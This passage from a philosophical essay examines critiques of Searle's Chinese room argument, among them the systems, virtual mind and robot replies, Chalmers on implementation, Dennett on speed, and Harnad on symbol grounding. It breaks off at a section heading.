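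Harnad, who takes Searle's side against the systems reply, accepts a difference of this kind. In a debate published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), he granted that a program able to correspond like a pen-pal could support a consistent interpretation of its symbols, which a stone or a thermostat could not, but he denied that this amounts to understanding. Defenders of the systems reply can therefore exclude stomachs, but they still have to explain why a system that we can consistently interpret as understanding Chinese really does understand it.

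### The exchange of 1982

Searle and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued about the systems reply in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in June 1982. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter had reprinted Searle's paper in their book *The Mind's I*, followed by a commentary intended to refute it. The commentary quoted Searle as mocking the idea that a man and "a few slips of paper" might together understand Chinese. Searle had actually written "bits of paper", and in a review of the book he accused Dennett and Hofstadter of fabricating a quotation that directly contradicted his meaning. Dennett apologised for the mistake but said their argument did not depend on it.

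Dennett thought that either phrase made the system sound much like a man on his own. A program that could pass any Turing test would be many orders of magnitude larger than any written so far. He suggested imagining the man with "the Library of Congress with its attendant staff", a system that might well have powers none of its parts has. This makes the systems reply easier to accept, but it doesn't explain how such a system would come to understand Chinese.

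Dennett said that he understands English and that his brain does not. Searle found this as implausible as saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." Dennett replied that the comparison depends on the verb. If we replace "digest" with "enjoy", it is no longer natural to attribute the activity to a part of the body. He argued that we should not expect to find a part of him that enjoys the pizza, and that it is likewise wrong to deny that the system understands Chinese because none of its parts does.

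Searle answered that he had never argued that way. He accepted that wholes can have properties their parts lack, and even thought that mental states are higher-level features of the brain, as liquidity is a feature of water but not of its individual molecules. He objected that neither the operator nor the whole system has any way to attach meaning to the Chinese symbols. He said that making the system as large as the Library of Congress doesn't help, and that no defender of the systems reply had even begun to show how such a system could do it.

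This argument is better than the one Copeland attacks, and it seriously challenges the systems reply. But it relies on the premise that handling symbols by their form is not enough for meaning, and the operator no longer contributes much to it. When Searle wanted to show that the system has no way to attach meanings, he went back to the man who memorises everything and repeated that the system contains nothing that is not in the man. He therefore seems to have argued from the man to the system after denying, in the same letter, that he did so. If the premise about symbols is true on independent grounds, he doesn't need the man, but if he needs the man to support it, he also needs something like the Part-Of principle.

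### The virtual mind reply

Defenders of the virtual mind reply think that running the program may create a separate mind, and that this mind, rather than the whole system, is what understands. Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the issue is whether the running computer creates understanding, which does not require the computer itself to understand.

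A defender of the virtual mind reply can agree with Searle that the computer is in the same situation as the operator, without any qualification about processors. Both might merely host a mind, and neither would understand Chinese. Strong AI could still survive in a slightly different form.

Maudlin developed the point in 1989, arguing that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". Chalmers took a similar view in 1996. He called the operator a "demon" who only keeps the causal process going, and suggested that we might see the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space." Haugeland applied this to the memorising variant. Searle asks what it would be like to consciously implement another mind inside his own, and Haugeland answers that we cannot infer from the implementer's failure to understand Chinese whether the mind he implements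 understands it.

The computer scientist Donald Perlis developed the idea in the debate that Hayes and colleagues published. Computers often run one level of processing on top of another. A program in a high-level language, for example, may run as machine instructions, which the processor carries out through simpler operations. Perlis supposed that Searle's brain produces Searle's mind in a comparable way, and that Searle, by carrying out the memorised program, produces a further mind, which Perlis jokingly named "Virtual Jah-Sur". Searle would know that he was laboriously following instructions to make odd noises, while Virtual Jah-Sur would know that the noises were Mandarin words and would notice none of the effort.

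### One operator and two life histories

Cole made the case for two minds more concrete by considering what the people outside the room talk about. Schank's programs answered questions about somebody else in a restaurant, so it didn't matter who was answering. In an unrestricted conversation, people would ask in Chinese "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The operator can't give his own answers because he doesn't know what the questions are.

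Suppose the operator is an American, 185 centimetres tall, who had toast for breakfast. The Chinese answers might describe someone 160 centimetres tall who lives in Chengdu and had rice porridge. If a much shorter operator who skipped breakfast took his place and followed the rules correctly, the answers would stay exactly the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the operator's traits as "causally inert" in producing the answers. He works hard, but his memories and opinions have no effect on the self-description in the answers.

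In 1991 Cole extended the thought experiment by having the same operator run a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Korean answers might describe someone who lives in Busan and has never learned Chinese, while the Chinese answers describe someone in Chengdu who knows no Korean. These life histories are incompatible, and neither is the operator's.

If both sets of answers come from real minds, there must be two minds, because no single mind can both know Korean and not know it. They can't both be identical with the machine, because two things identical with a third are identical with each other. It would be arbitrary to say that the machine is the person from Chengdu and not the one from Busan. Cole concludes that neither mind is the operator or the machine, and that minds in general are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them.

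Someone who prefers the systems reply could say that the machine understands both languages and keeps two separate sets of records. The answerers' denials that they know Korean or Chinese would then be false. Cole's version has the advantage of letting each answerer be right about what he or she knows.

The larger difficulty is that the example gives us no reason to believe in either mind. A novelist can write long, consistent letters from two characters with incompatible pasts without bringing any extra people into existence. A video game character can "understand Chinese" in the story without understanding anything. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that if running the program creates understanding, somebody other than the operator understands. That is enough to show that questioning him is a poor test of whether running the program creates understanding. *Computer Processes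 and Virtual Persons* (Rapaport 1990) is generally sympathetic to Cole's arguments and tries to clarify and extend the issues they raise.

### Harnad's and Penrose's objections

Harnad thinks that believers in virtual minds mistake their own interpretation for a fact about the machine. In the debate with Perlis that Hayes and colleagues published, he said that "virtual mind" just means a symbol system that we can systematically interpret as if it had a mind. He saw no more reason to confuse simulated understanding with real understanding than to confuse a simulated fire with a real one. He also found it odd that memorising rules should split a man's mind, since the normal causes of multiple personality, he said, are things like early sexual abuse.

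Perlis and Harnad even disagreed about chess. Perlis imagined a person who follows rules about pixels and motor commands that produce brilliant chess. He thought that chess was obviously being played, though not by that person. Harnad denied this because he thought that chess needs a player and that a chess program has "nobody home". If he is right, the person with Turing's instruction book isn't part of a system that plays chess, and neither is any computer. Many people who share his doubts about whether the system understands Chinese will find this hard to accept, since we ordinarily say that a machine that beats us at chess has played us.

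Harnad accepted that a second, hidden mind is logically possible, and he did not claim that Searle has a proof. He pointed out that nobody can prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, yet we reasonably believe that it doesn't. In his view, before Searle's thought experiment, nothing could contradict us if we attributed understanding to a computer. Searle found a way to look inside by making himself an implementation of the same program and reporting honestly that he understood nothing.

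The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose raised a similar objection in 2002. In his version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the room is as large as India and Indians do the processing. He found it very implausible that carrying out the procedure creates "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that doesn't affect the consciousness of the person doing it. The idea is strange, but defenders of the virtual mind reply already accept that the operator won't notice the mind he is producing. Penrose's surprise is evidence against the reply only if we have some reason to expect the operator to notice.

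### Who begs the question

Searle accused defenders of the systems reply of begging the question by assuming without argument that the system understands Chinese. The charge seems right against Kurzweil, who infers understanding from the system's performance, which is the inference Searle disputes. Copeland observes that if we asked the system, it would answer in good Chinese that it understands, but everyone agrees that this answer can't settle the question.

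Perlis brought the same charge against Searle. Computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computation, already implies that understanding can arise at a higher level from steps that involve no understanding. Searle describes such steps and declares that nothing there understands Chinese. Perlis thinks Searle might as well have said at the start that symbol handling never produces understanding, because the room adds nothing to that claim. When Harnad sets out the argument, he asks whether Searle would understand Chinese and whether anyone or anything else in him would. He answers "No" to both, but Searle's honest testimony supports only the first answer.

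Perlis is mostly right about this. The operator will say that he understands nothing whether Searle is correct or a virtual mind speaks Chinese, so his report can't help us choose between the two views. It does count against anyone who expected the person running the program to learn Chinese by running it. The room also shows vividly how much one has to believe to accept that a mind is present, and some people reasonably become less confident of computationalism when they think it through. But the operator's report is what a reader who already found the virtual mind view plausible would expect.

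Searle set out to show that no computer could understand by virtue of its program, so his critics only need to show that his argument doesn't rule out a system or a virtual mind that does. Perlis said explicitly that he was attacking a supposed disproof of computationalism and wasn't trying to prove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaffer argued in 2009 that familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but that a version about what is possible succeeds, because in some possible worlds understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. Searle would presumably deny that such worlds exist, so this version may only shift the disagreement to whether they do.

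To show that an actual computer understands Chinese, one needs evidence about that computer and a reason to count it as evidence of understanding that doesn't simply assume good answers are enough. The systems reply provides neither. Copeland thinks that Searle's argument is invalid, but that its conclusion happens to be true of SAM.

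## The view that a processor does not do what the operator does

Defenders of the systems reply usually accept that the operator does the work of a processor, but some critics reject this. They point out that the operator reads rules in English, understands them and decides to obey them, and that a processor does none of this. If the two do different things, the operator's failure to understand Chinese may be poor evidence about the machine.

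### Following a rule and changing state

When the operator follows a rule, he reads an English sentence, judges that a shape in front of him is the one it describes, and acts on the rule because he understands it. He can misread the rule, lose his place, or get fed up and leave.

In a processor, an instruction is a pattern of high and low voltages. When the pattern reaches the circuits, it opens some electronic switches and closes others, which changes voltages elsewhere. In *Understanding the Chinese Room*, an essay on his personal website, Rosenfelder says that "symbol manipulation" is an abstraction and that computers really do "voltage manipulation". His example is the pattern 00101010, which can represent the number 42, an asterisk or a command to subtract. The machine subtracts if the pattern arrives where instructions go, and it displays an asterisk if the pattern arrives as text for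 the screen. The circuits don't look the pattern up to find out which of these it represents.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of cognitive science Margaret Boden observed in 1988 that the operator, unlike a computer's processor, is a conscious agent. Searle asks us to imagine the job from the point of view of whoever is doing it, but nobody in a computer has that point of view.

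Searle himself came to stress this difference, although he wrote in Scientific American (1990) that manipulating formal symbols is "exactly what the computer does". *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 2002), the text of an address he gave about ten years after the original Chinese room paper, contrasts a person who computes by hand with a machine. The person consciously follows the rules, and this explains what he writes down. The machine "is not literally following any rules at all", although its designers make it behave exactly as if it were.

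### Less than the operator, or a different task

Searle can treat this difference as further support for his conclusion. If a man who understands his instructions can't learn from them what the Chinese means, a device that doesn't even understand its instructions seems worse placed to do so. The sameness claim allows the operator to have advantages of this kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative to Searle's 1984 argument, which treats a computer as starting with syntax and needing to reach semantics. A computer doesn't recognize its symbols as symbols, so perhaps it starts instead as a physical system in which some states cause others. The question is then whether the right kind of causes could amount to meaning. The encyclopedia gives the example of a toaster, which rewrites 0s as 1s if we call a light square of bread "0" and a dark one "1". The heat makes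 the toast and the digits are only our way of describing it, so we don't need to explain how the toaster gets from syntax to toast.

This is a fair objection to how Searle sets up the problem, but it doesn't show that a computer understands anything. We know how heat browns bread, but nobody has a comparable account of how changing voltages could produce knowledge of what a hamburger is. Although the critics have shown that one description of the task is misleading, they have not explained how a computer could succeed at it under a better one.

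Proponents of this view also need to find an advantage that the processor has over the man. The most promising candidate is that each state of a processor directly causes the next, whereas in the room the next state occurs only because the man has read something and decided to act on it.

### Boden and Haugeland on what instructions mean

Boden also argued that programs aren't pure syntax, because running one makes things happen. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that a program's "inherent procedural consequences" give it "a toehold in semantics". She adds that this semantics is causal, not denotational, so it doesn't yet connect words with the things they stand for. The encyclopedia mentions characters in a program that make the computer turn a pixel red or make a car's transmission shift gears. We can reasonably say that the first command means "make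 this pixel red", because that is what it makes the machine do.

Boden applied the same idea to the room in what she called the English reply. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's lecture notes *Boden's Reply* explain that the operator must understand enough English to follow the rulebook, so the room has some intentionality. Running the program already involves a minimal kind of intentionality, because a program takes in information and causes events that depend on it.

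According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Haugeland argued in 2002 that a processor must, in a sense, understand the commands in its program, since it carries them out as specified. He thought we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we see its processor as responding to the commands as meaningful.

This seems to credit the processor with too much. A player piano strikes the right note for each hole in its paper roll, and we could say that it responds to the holes as meaning notes. But we can also explain everything it does in terms of air pressure and levers, and few people would conclude that it understands the roll. Haugeland could answer that this explanation no longer describes the piano as playing from a roll, just as we no longer describe a computer as executing a program if we mention only its voltages. Searle would be happy to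 stop describing the computer as executing a program, except as a way of speaking.

Even if Boden and Haugeland are right, the processor would understand only commands such as "compare these two patterns" and "copy that one here", not the story. The operator understands the English versions of those commands and still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. The processor would have a weaker grasp of the commands than he does.

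Neither Boden nor Haugeland thought that understanding commands was enough. Boden used such understanding as a toehold to argue that a robot might have causal powers that enable it to refer to a hamburger. Haugeland looked for the meaning of a computer's data in a wider system that uses sensors to represent external objects. He also held that genuine intelligence requires a capacity for commitment in how one lives, by which he meant love. The operator is much more likely to meet that standard than a processor.

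### Fodor's objection to the man in the middle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had defended a version of the robot reply in 1980, raised a different objection in 1991, based on direct causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to define "instantiation" so that a symbol has to be the proximate cause of its effect, with nothing in between. In the room, a character on the paper affects the output only through the operator, who sees it, consults the rulebook and decides to obey before he moves the pen. On Fodor's definition, the room therefore doesn't implement the program that a Chinese speaker's brain implements, and the operator's failure to understand would be irrelevant to anything that does.

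If Fodor is right, Searle's argument fails at its first step, because the operator isn't running the program. Searle called Fodor's objection "perhaps the most desperate" of the "zillions" of criticisms of the Chinese room. He took Fodor to be saying that the operator isn't implementing the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to implement them, and he complained that Fodor gave no argument for this.

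Ordinary usage supports Searle. It would be odd to say that Turing wasn't running his own chess program when he worked out its moves with pencil and paper. Similarly, a child doing long division is using the method she learned at school, even though she intends every step.

Fodor can define a technical term as he likes, but he then needs a reason to think that a person in the causal chain makes a difference to understanding. A clerk could replace one switch in a computer, opening and closing the circuit as instructed, quickly enough that no other part is affected. On Fodor's definition, the machine would then seem to have stopped implementing its program, although its answers are the same. If it understood Chinese before the change, it is hard to believe that it stopped understanding because of the clerk.

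The definition also creates a problem for strong AI, because the causal route from one step to the next now matters as well as the program. A supporter of strong AI who accepts this is closer to Searle's view that the physical details matter.

### Whether computation depends on an observer

Fodor and Searle disagree about whether the operator runs a certain program, but in their exchange both assume that there is a fact about which program something is running. In his address, Searle denied that there is such a fact for computers.

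Searle said that his original argument had mistakenly assumed that computers handle symbols. The Chinese room was supposed to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. He compared computers with carburettors. We define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody says that you could make one out of pigeons. But we define a computer in terms of 0s and 1s, and anything can be a 0 or a 1 if somebody treats it as one. He claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he said, would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

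Searle didn't deny that we can discover patterns in nature. He said we might find objects shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only for people who used them that way. In the same sense, he argued, a computer computes only for its users.

By this stage, Searle thought the operator was a clearer case of computing than the computer. The operator consciously works through the rules, so he follows a program whatever anyone outside the room thinks, whereas an electronic computer runs a program only relative to somebody who interprets it. This doesn't weaken Searle's conclusion about understanding, since the computer lacks even the operator's conscious rule-following. But he can less easily say that a computer just does what the operator does.

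### What a wall would have done

Searle's critics answered that his definition of running a program was too weak. Chalmers's parody about recipes and cakes points to what this definition leaves out, since a recipe determines what happens to the ingredients when somebody carries it out. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) similarly describes programming as reorganizing which of an object's states lead to which others, and he holds that this is precisely what could give an object a mind.

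*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) turns the idea into a definition. A physical system implements a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's formal states so that, whenever one formal state leads to another, the physical state matching the first reliably causes the physical state matching the second.

A turnstile is a simple example. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. Its "program" has four rules:

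- If it is locked and gets a coin, it unlocks.
- If it is locked and gets a push, it stays locked.
- If it is unlocked and gets a push, it lets one person through and locks.
- If it is unlocked and gets a coin, it stays unlocked.

If every passenger pays one morning, nobody pushes the locked gate. For the turnstile to implement the program, it must still be true that the gate would have held if somebody had pushed it. Philosophers call claims about what would have happened *counterfactuals*, and a system implements a program only if the counterfactuals the program requires are true of that system.

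Searle's wall fails this test. Someone with a complete record of the wall's molecules could perhaps match ten minutes of their movements to ten minutes of somebody typing in Wordstar. But if the typist had pressed a different key, Wordstar would have gone into a different state, and there is no reason to think the molecules' movements would have matched that state too.

Chalmers gives a rough idea of how demanding the requirement is with the example of a computation whose state has 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. The computation has 10<sup>1000</sup> possible overall states, and there is a rule for what must follow each one. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these rules at less than one in 10<sup>1000</sup> raised to the power of 10<sup>1000</sup>. He accepts that every object implements some trivial computations, such as one with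 a single state, and that the computer on his desk implements many computations at once, but he argues that very few objects implement any given complicated one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block and Haugeland gave similar answers in 2002. Haugeland added that symbols must be things a system can write and later read back, which rules out a chance pattern in a wall.

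Schweizer rejects the stricter definition and defends a simpler one from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which requires only that the physical states map onto the formal ones and that the transitions match. Its attraction is that it adds nothing to the mathematical theory of computation. But Putnam himself argued that on a definition of this kind almost any object implements every computation with a finite number of states, at least over a limited period. Most people will see that as a good reason to require more than such a mapping.

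Searle had expected this kind of answer. He conceded that a better definition, which included causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. He thought this didn't help, because the deeper problem was that somebody still has to treat physical states as symbols. Georges Rey replied that this doesn't follow. Physics has no term for being a logical "1", but that doesn't make it a matter of interpretation. Physics has no term for a traffic jam either, and traffic jams exist however people describe them.

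Rey seems to be right. We can choose whether to call the high voltage "1" or "0", but we can't choose whether pressing another key would have led to another state. This is enough to make it a fact that a laptop is running a word processor and the wall behind it isn't.

Chalmers's definition seems to count the operator as running the program. A conscientious operator would reliably have handed back different characters if the question had been different, and the definition doesn't require that nobody intervene between one state and the next. Anyone who uses counterfactuals to answer Searle about the wall will therefore find it harder to agree with Fodor about the room.

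The definition also leaves open whether running the right program produces understanding. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) replied to Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it, just as it can't implement a furnace. Chalmers agrees about things like digestion, since a computer could implement the same computation as a stomach without digesting anything. But he thinks minds are different because the right causal organization is enough to produce one, which Harnad denies.

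### Dennett on slow minds

A processor is also far faster than a man with a rulebook. Dennett thinks this matters because a creature that can't work out what is going on around it in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. Only the fast one could guide a body through the real world, so Dennett says we may call it literally a mind and refuse to call the slow one a mind. He doesn't think speed adds a mysterious ingredient, since the slow machine would manage just as well if the rest of the world slowed down by the same amount.

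Unlike most of the other differences, speed is something the computer has and the operator lacks, but it is less clear that speed is relevant to understanding. Knowing what a letter says doesn't require quickness the way dodging a car does, and the operator's job is more like answering letters. Maudlin, who gave his own example of a slow computer that worked by moving water between buckets, denied that slowness rules out thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's main claim was about understanding, not quick-wittedness.

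Searle wouldn't have attributed a mind even to the fast machine. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Searle says that a robot that gets around in the world successfully "might be a total zombie", meaning something that looks and acts like a person but has no conscious experience. Dennett objects that Searle is relying on a power of the brain that has no effect on anything others could observe.

Dennett's concern with speed also led him to doubt that electronic computers would have minds. He thought neurons might use the molecules inside them to process information, in which case perhaps no electronic computer could keep up with a brain. In 1987, he was ready to bet that anything with the real-time cleverness of C3PO, the robot in Star Wars, would have an organic brain controlling it. He saw no conflict between this doubt and strong AI, because he took strong AI to be only the claim that anything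 running the right program fast enough has a mind.

### The luminous room

In 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined a person in a dark room who waves a magnet to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so the person concludes that the theory is false. This is a mistake, because a hand moves back and forth only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. Steven Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing the computation down so much that we no longer recognize it as understanding.

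The luminous room doesn't support Dennett's view of slow machines. The waving magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate too slowly for us to see. If the Chinese room were like that, it would understand without our noticing, whereas Dennett would say that it is too slow to have a mind. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room understands nothing, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation, but they objected to how he had reached that conclusion.

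The example is a good warning against trusting what seems obvious. But we believe in the invisible waves from the magnet because a well-tested theory predicts them and instruments can detect waves of that kind. We have no such theory of how understanding depends on the speed of a computation, and no instrument for detecting small amounts of understanding. So the Churchlands have shown that Searle could be wrong about the room, but they haven't given us a reason to think that he is.

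### How slow the operator would be

A computer could run a large language model about a trillion times faster than the operator could by hand. Suppose that for each token, which is a word or a piece of one, the model uses 49 billion parameters, numbers whose values were fixed by its training. If each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, the operator has to do 98 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, with no breaks for sleep, a token would take him about 3,100 years, and a reply of 20 tokens about 62,000 years. A computer that produces ten tokens a second would finish the same reply in two seconds.

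The rulebook would also be enormous. Rosenfelder estimated that a three-line rule for each neuron in the brain, assuming ten billion neurons, would fill 200,000 thick volumes and six miles of shelves. He has since noted that 86 billion is a better count, which would require about fifty miles of shelves.

Nobody could carry out Searle's test on a program of this size. We imagine the man in the room looking up some characters and copying out a few others, but most of the work would be nothing like that. Working day and night for fifty years, he would complete less than 2 percent of one token, so producing that token would take about sixty operators, one after another. His honest report that he understood nothing would therefore cover only a tiny part of the process. With so many operators, it is more natural to say that the system runs the program than that any one of them does.

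But the figure doesn't refute Searle, who needs only the possibility of such an operator and can imagine him living long enough to finish the job. Slowing every step by the same factor leaves the steps and their order unchanged, so anyone who thinks that only the fast version understands has to explain what the speed contributes. Nor is speed by itself evidence that the computer understands. A pocket calculator does long division much faster than the operator can, but hardly anyone thinks that it understands numbers better.

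## The view that humans differ because their causal relations to the world can be changed

Other critics of Searle think the operator's problem is that he is cut off from the world outside the room. Someone learning Chinese ordinarily can go to a restaurant, point at a dumpling and ask what it is called. If she later calls a hamburger by that name, the waiter can correct her. The operator has no way to connect the word with dumplings.

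This suggests a way to accept Searle's verdict on the computer without worrying about ourselves. Perhaps humans understand because their causal relations to the world can change, and the computer's can't. This reply doesn't belong to any one philosopher, and it could mean at least three things:

- Human words are causally connected to the things they are about.
- Humans can gain such connections, and revise them, by learning.
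- Humans can alter the connections by acting, for example by walking over to look at something more closely.

These are separate claims. A thermometer is causally connected to the temperature but never learns anything, and a paralysed patient can learn a new word without moving.

### The robot reply and Searle's answer

Searle heard an early version of this view from researchers at Yale and called it the robot reply. They proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it would do something very much like walking, hammering nails and eating. They said such a robot would really understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea's appeal by pointing out that most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, made or tasted one, or because people have explained hamburgers to us in terms of things we already knew in those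 ways.

Searle first pointed out that if the robot needs causal relations with the outside world to understand, then understanding isn't just a matter of handling symbols, and strong AI as he defined it is false. He is right, but his critics can admit that the program isn't enough and still believe that a computer with a camera understands.

Searle's main answer was to imagine the operator inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the operator receives come from the camera, and some he hands back drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. In the encyclopedia's version, the camera's output reaches him as binary digits on a ticker tape, and his rulebook has extra rules for them. When a hamburger comes into view, he sees only more digits. Searle concluded that neither the operator nor the robot understands anything, and that the robot is just "an ingenious mechanical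 dummy."

Searle is surely right that the operator has more work to do and no more idea what it is about, but the reply was about the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the robot, asked in Chinese what it saw, might answer "My old friend Shakey", whereas the operator, asked in English over the phone, might complain of seeing the same four walls. If the robot damaged Tokyo, nobody would hold the operator responsible, since he was only following the instructions in his notebooks. Boden argued that the operator plays the part of the robot's brain, and that psychologists credit seeing bean sprouts to people, whose brains enable them to do it, rather than to the brains themselves. She therefore thought Searle was wrong to look for understanding in the operator.

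Searle's answer to the robot reply thus relies again on inferring that the whole system doesn't understand because the operator doesn't. Against the systems reply, Searle could have the man internalise the rulebook by memorising it, but the man cannot internalise the robot's camera in this way.

### Harnad on sensors and symbol grounding

Harnad, who defends Searle against the systems reply, thought sensors make an important difference. A camera turns light into signals, and no program can do that by itself. In his 1989 paper, he argued that Searle's test works only if Searle can do everything the system does and still fail to understand. An operator who receives only the camera's output is doing part of the robot's work, so his failure to understand doesn't show whether the whole robot understands. To do all of it, he would have to replace the camera and look at the hamburger himself, and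 then he would be seeing it.

The sameness claim is limited because a robot has a sensor, such as a camera, that the operator lacks. A critic who thinks that sensing matters can point to it as a relevant difference. Searle could correctly reply that the camera is not part of the computer, but that would leave open whether a computer with a camera understands.

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), Harnad explained why sensing might matter. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters they looked up would lead only to other strings, so they would never learn what any of them meant. Harnad proposed that some basic symbols get their meaning from our ability to recognise, through the senses, the things they name, and that we can build further symbols out of these. A child who can recognise horses and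 stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then pick out the first zebra she sees.

Rapaport could accept this example too. He looks for meaning in connections among internal symbols, and he counts representations from the senses among those symbols.

Harnad didn't claim that grounding is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2012 that even a robot whose symbols are grounded in the world could lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding something. On this view, the robot might name every zebra correctly without experiencing anything.

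### Fodor on the wrong kind of link

In his defence of the robot reply, published alongside Searle's paper in 1980, Fodor accepted much of what Searle said. The encyclopedia quotes him as admitting that running the brain's program "is not, in and of itself, sufficient" for having the beliefs that go with it. But he thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it. A connection that runs through a little man in the robot's head is obviously not the right kind. Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that this connection fails, but had concluded that every connection would.

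If a friend describes a football match to you over the phone, the match affects what you hear, but you aren't seeing it. People in the stadium do see it by being causally connected to it, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the phone call that nobody sees matches this way.

Searle replied to Fodor that his argument works for any causal connection between symbols and the world. Suppose egg foo yung causes the Chinese symbol for egg foo yung to turn up in the room. The operator has no way of knowing this, so the symbol still means nothing to him. Searle added that if the causal link doesn't teach the operator what the symbol means, it contributes nothing to his understanding. If it does, his understanding consists in what he has learned, and the link matters only because it taught him.

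This answer is stronger than the one about the man in the robot's head, because it applies to causal links in general. But it depends on taking the operator's point of view. Fodor was asking whether the symbol means anything to the robot, which is a different question from whether it means anything to the operator. Searle also assumes that what somebody learns from a causal link must be something beyond causal links. Fodor could answer that knowing the meaning is just having the right connections, as being hot is just having fast-moving molecules. Searle doesn't argue against this identification, but Fodor hadn't argued much for it either, and he admitted in 1980 that he couldn't say what the right connections were.

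He spent much of the next two decades trying to. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) describes the view he was working with by then, that the content of a mental state consists only of causal or lawlike relations between states of the brain and the world. Fodor wanted to combine this with the idea that thinking is computation. The brain would process symbols by their form, as a computer does, and the symbols would get their meaning from their relations to the world.

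### Externalism and the brain in a vat

The robot reply fits well with externalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy links it to causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to a thing because of how the word's use is causally related to that thing. These theories were gaining ground when Searle published his argument. They make it easier to see how a system could meet every internal condition for understanding and still not be thinking about hamburgers.

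In 1981, Hilary Putnam described a brain in a vat, attached to a computer that feeds it the experience of a normal life. Suppose the brain has always been there and has never had any contact with hamburgers, or with people who have. According to Putnam, when it thinks the words "I would like a hamburger", it isn't thinking about hamburgers. It can't even wonder whether it is a brain in a vat, because its words "brain" and "vat" don't refer to brains or vats.

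This example is a problem for the idea that humans differ from computers. The brain in the vat is human, but if Putnam is right, its word "hamburger" is no better connected to hamburgers than the operator's Chinese symbol is. Moving the brain into a body would improve that connection, but on the same theory, moving a computer into a robot might do so too.

Searle resisted externalism. He thought that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have exactly the same mental states as he actually had, although most of his beliefs would be false. He also thought that when he looked at a tree, his brain activity was enough to produce the visual experience of a tree, and the real tree only determined whether he was seeing one or hallucinating. So although Searle agreed that humans differ from computers in understanding, he couldn't explain the difference by humans' causal relations to the world.

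How it feels to think about hamburgers could be a separate matter from what makes the thought about hamburgers. Most people who first hear about the vat probably side with Searle because the brain's life would feel just like ours, but Putnam is fairly convincing on what makes a thought about something. If nobody on a distant planet has ever had contact with Searle, it is hard to see how any of their thoughts could be about him, even if one of them happens to imagine someone exactly like him.

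### Learning a language

Searle's egg foo yung example shows that the operator could have a causal connection to hamburgers and never find out, which is a reason to look at how people acquire their connections. In a passage reprinted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*, Boden writes that to learn a language is "to set up the relevant causal connections". Some of these connect words to the world, such as "cat" to the thing on the mat. Others connect words to the mental procedures we use to interpret them, which we can't observe in ourselves. She treats words and sentences as small programs that start mental activity in anyone who knows the language.

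The operator lacks both kinds of connection for Chinese. He has many of both for English, but Boden points out that he hardly uses them. He never applies what he knows about restaurants to the Chinese symbols. He could forget 99 percent of his English vocabulary, including "restaurant", and still do his job, as long as he kept words such as "find", "compare" and "if".

In a passage from *The Mechanical Mind* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane imagines that Searle, as the operator, has memorised the rules and starts to act "in the world of Chinese people". Crane says it is plausible that Searle would before long realise what the symbols mean. He adds that the symbols might begin to have meaning if the outside world has some effect on the room, though he accepts that thinking would then be more than handling symbols.

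Crane is probably right that the man would soon notice that people often make a certain sound when there are dumplings around. But the man would work this out using his eyes and intelligence, as any traveller does, and he might do it sooner without the rulebook. His case therefore doesn't tell us whether a machine could do the same.

Helen Keller's case, which Rapaport compared with the Chinese room in 2006, is more instructive. Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child. When Anne Sullivan began to spell words into her hand in 1887, Keller soon learned to copy the finger movements, but by her own account she didn't know that they were words. Then Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller suddenly realized that the movements stood for what she was feeling. Until then, she had been in much the same position with respect to "water"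 as the operator is with respect to Chinese, and she needed a chance to feel the word and the water together.

Anyone who thinks that learning matters can point out that one new connection turned Keller's copied movements into a word. Searle can answer that she was already a conscious child who knew what water felt like, and that the connection helped because she noticed it. Her case shows that learning can bring understanding to someone who has a mind, but not that it could do so for something without one.

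### Kugel on programs that change

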